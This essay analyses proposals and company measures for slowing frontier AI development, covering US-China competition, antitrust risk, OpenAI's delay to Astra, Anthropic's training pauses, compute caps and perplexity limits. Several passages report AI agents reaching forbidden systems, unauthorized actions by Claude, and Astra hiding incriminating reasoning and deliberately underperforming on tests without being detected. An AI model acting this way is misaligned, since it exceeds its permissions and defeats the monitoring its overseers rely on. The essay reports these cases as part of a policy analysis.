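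That last objection is the most useful because it holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere. A policy that benefits a company can also be good for everyone else, so a selfish motive does not make the policy wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than the company to set and enforce the limits.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a different test when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. The challenge has some force, since a company that says it is in danger of losing control of its models should be willing to give up something. But refusing to pause alone would not prove bad faith, because in the upper half of the table even a sincere developer would pause only if its rival did too.

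A fairer test is whether the companies take steps that would reduce their lead only slightly, such as admitting evaluators or waiting briefly before using a new model for research. Sacks had been promoting the argument that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, so it is not clear that he wanted the companies to accept his dare.

### The lead over China

Amodei accepts a version of that argument. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead over authoritarian states, above all China, allows, because Chinese projects would overtake American companies that slowed down more. On this reasoning, a nine-month lead allows at most nine months of delay, and less if the United States wants to keep some of its lead.

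Chip export controls are part of the argument about pausing because, if they work, they create more room to slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes democracies as having a substantial lead in computing power, which it credits partly to export controls. The Washington Examiner article disputes that the controls have locked in an American advantage.

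Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. These aims are in tension because China might see the restrictions as proof that the United States intends to win the race rather than ease the competition. But they are still compatible. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China while the chip controls remained.

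The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes the same American lead but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Lawfare describes its main proposal, Plan A, as a policy plan for delaying superintelligence. Lifland expects good safeguards to take far longer to develop than the American lead allows, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to stop AI research first and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing while the United States tried to slow China down.

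The risk formula can show when such a gamble lowers the expected risk. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being first, and stopping alone would halve that chance. Suppose also that the risk is 10% if the United States is first and 20% if China is, and that a pause halves the risk from each country that joins it. The total risk is then 12% if both countries continue, 14% if only the United States stops and 6% if both stop. If China would never agree to stop while American research continued, stopping first lowers the expected risk as long as China has more than a 25% chance of following. If talks had a 20% chance of succeeding without the United States stopping first, an American pause would have to raise that chance above 40%.

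Those figures make Lifland's plan look somewhat worse than it is, because the plan lets the United States resume before it has lost its lead. The United States would therefore lose less if its offer failed. But the lead is short, negotiations between governments are slow, and the United States would have to judge whether China was stalling. Lifland's case also depends on a pause persuading Beijing, and there is little evidence on whether it would. A pause might show Chinese officials that the United States is serious, but it might also convince them that they could catch up by prolonging the talks.

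### Antitrust law

American companies cannot simply agree among themselves to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Under the rule of reason, courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

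The companies could not count on a safety defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause after a failed safety test, because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in the deal. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the prospect of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

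The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how binding the arrangement is. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk rises sharply if the companies sign a contract with each other, and is somewhere in between if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

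Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this proves the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

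They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The court would have to decide whether public agreement with an essay amounts to a contract or conspiracy, though endorsing a direction seems very different from fixing a rate of progress. But even a weak case can make companies more cautious about discussing the specifics that a joint pause would need.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes competition experts' views on whether slowing down AI development for safety deserves special treatment under antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a prompt answer when companies ask whether a particular plan would be lawful. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another thought the question was misplaced and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance.

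Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that frontier companies can already do more safety work together under antitrust law than the debate over an exemption suggests. This is probably true of sharing test methods or reporting incidents, but a mutual promise to stop training, which matters most for a pause, is the hardest case.

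Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle if companies agree among themselves to pause, though any one of them could still stop by itself. The obstacle would largely disappear if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a stated level of capability, because companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. It would also bind rivals that had never endorsed Amodei's essay, although it could not bind developers in China.

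## What developers have slowed so far and how much time it buys

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed parts of their own work since July 2026, though no law or joint agreement requires them to pause. Neither has stopped training more capable models altogether. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's main measures would gain between a few days and a few weeks.

### OpenAI's delay to Astra

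As soon as OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. After a model learns to predict text in pretraining, reinforcement learning trains it by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

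On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a model rated Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so this was the first real test of that promise. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of a stricter security standard and let the rest continue. Many jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems.

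The delay was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Customers got the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. None of OpenAI's announcements gives an original release date, so the actual delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days.

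OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. In July, by contrast, agents were on the open internet for 11 days before an alert led to an investigation.

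Astra also behaved better than its predecessor. In tests that OpenAI built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits much of this to long-running alignment work, including changes to pretraining, so the August delay doesn't account for all of the improvement. Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

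### Anthropic's delays and its 14-day wait

In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It changed its mind within about two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

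Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

The best-known measure Amodei announced on 30 November is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about the delay. In it, Amodei says the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The passage concerns the start of training, though some coverage, including CyberScoop's, presented the delay as one to a release.

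During the delay, Anthropic can still research better training methods and use and improve the models it has already pretrained. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The announcement does not rule that out. One reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a large sacrifice to make for a fake slowdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved and more than 100 are in the process, including several of the most senior capability leads. If they stay in their new jobs, their move may slow Anthropic more than delaying one training run.

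Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the new model during that time, and the rule does not restrict the use of older models in capability research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of his recommended minimum.

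Anthropic has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that the release pause will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.

Investors did not seem to mind these measures, despite their costs. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) contrasts this rise with growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

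### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee but reports independently on the company's safety. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation in September, and he wrote in a November essay that the work had begun. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic is the main published result so far.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. Anthropic proposes to measure how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. The data on computing power would fill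 a gap in METR's autumn assessment.

Evaluators make other measures verifiable, which matters because rivals have little reason to match a slowdown they can't check. An evaluator with an employee's access could find out whether Anthropic had a training run ready in November, or whether a new model stayed out of capability research for 14 days. Evaluators do not slow anything by themselves, however, and Anthropic has not said that they could order it to stop.

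### How much time the measures buy

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What it holds back | What can continue | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release delay | Customers' access to a model | Training and internal use | No estimate |
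| Six-week pretraining delay | One training run | Research and other training | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period | Use of a new model in capability research | Safety work, and research with older models | About 2 weeks to the first milestone, 4 weeks to the second |
| 60–90 day waiting period | The same, for longer | The same | About 2 months to the first milestone, 3.5 to 5 months to the second |

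These are the middle values of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. He thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The estimates for the waiting periods are more likely to be too high, because they rest on generous assumptions. The estimate for the longer period assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could get round that wording with a series of modest upgrades. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only a trial.

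The 14-day wait buys more time than the six-week training delay because the delay happens only once and research continues throughout it, while the wait applies to each new model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster. During the 14-day wait, staff do the work they could have done in 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose about 2.3 days per model, or two weeks over six models.

The wait matters more as models arrive faster. If AI could produce a better successor in a week, and each successor had to wait two weeks before starting work on the next, a round of improvement could take three weeks instead of one. Amodei wants this effect and describes the rule as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

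Whether a few weeks are enough depends on how far behind the safeguards are. In the earlier example, where faster research used up time, the safeguards were ready a little over a month too late. A two-month delay would cover that gap, but a two-week delay would not. Both are far shorter than the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and the many years that Lifland considers necessary. But a waiting period should be unusually productive, because safety researchers have the newest model to study and capability researchers do not.

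### Safety evidence or caps on computing

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. A developer would have to make a sufficient safety argument before going further.

Alaga and Schuett (2023) had already proposed a similar rule in *Coordinated Pausing*, under which developers that stopped after a failed test could resume only when they reached certain safety thresholds. The best argument for such a rule is that it slows a developer for exactly as long as its safeguards are inadequate.

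It is hard to decide when they are adequate. Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that developers should not base their pace on safety cases for now, and would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Recent experience partly supports him. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated research because it could not say clearly what would count as crossing it, and Astra's ability to hide what it can do would weaken any safety argument that relied on tests.

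A cap avoids most of this because computing power is easy to count. In the simple model Cotra used, where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of the computing power available for experiments. The AI Futures Project's example would leave about 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. If the company had been using 50%, this would be a tenfold cut, and progress in methods would fall to about 32% of its former rate.

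The company could return to its old pace with ten times as much research labour. Cotra believes AI has already increased research labour at Anthropic by roughly that much, so a cap would have to count the computing power used to run research agents as well as experiments. Companies would also have an incentive to label capability research as safety work or customer service, and inspectors would need inside access to catch them.

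A cap is also a blunt rule, because it slows a developer with excellent safeguards as much as one with poor ones. A cap that is tight enough this year may be too loose next year if methods improve. Still, it seems the better way to slow down while nobody can reliably measure how safe a model is. Safety evidence would then be most useful for deciding when to relax the cap. Lifland still wants the government to have blocking powers, despite their problems, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

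### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

OpenAI has suggested something between the two. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. Labs would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

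A limit needs a unit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Text reaches a model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* tokens is:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is e^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means a better model. Each lab would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

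Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a METR commentator who thinks perplexity is a better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

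Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push labs to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. That shift could make development more dangerous, since OpenAI counts its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work.

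Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on how much the first drawback matters. It compared open-weight models whose pretraining had reached the same perplexity. Over time, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading labs, a fixed limit would stretch a year's progress to about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. That would gain far more time than a 14-day wait. But Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, particularly if a limit left labs with no other way to improve their models.

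### What governments require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) says it creates no legally binding rules, but *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

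The Accord covers how companies check their work, and its reported terms do not limit how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' September calls for a slowdown therefore won official support for more auditing, but apparently not for slowing down.

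An earlier executive order, from June, told federal agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), developers of such models could give the government confidential access for a review. The review could warn officials about a dangerous model, but it would not give them the power to stop training.

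No law in force appears to oblige a developer to stop at a given level of capability. California's SB 53 comes closest, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that had promised in its framework to halt could be fined for continuing, but the company writes the framework and can revise it. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both spare smaller labs, with a revenue cut-off of $500 million, according to Lawfare. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, a power that affects sales more than training.

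Stronger laws are still proposals. In August, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for a government power to block or deter the *deployment* of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei proposes letting the government also block training and internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. These additional powers matter for automated research because a model can speed up work on its successor without being released to customers.
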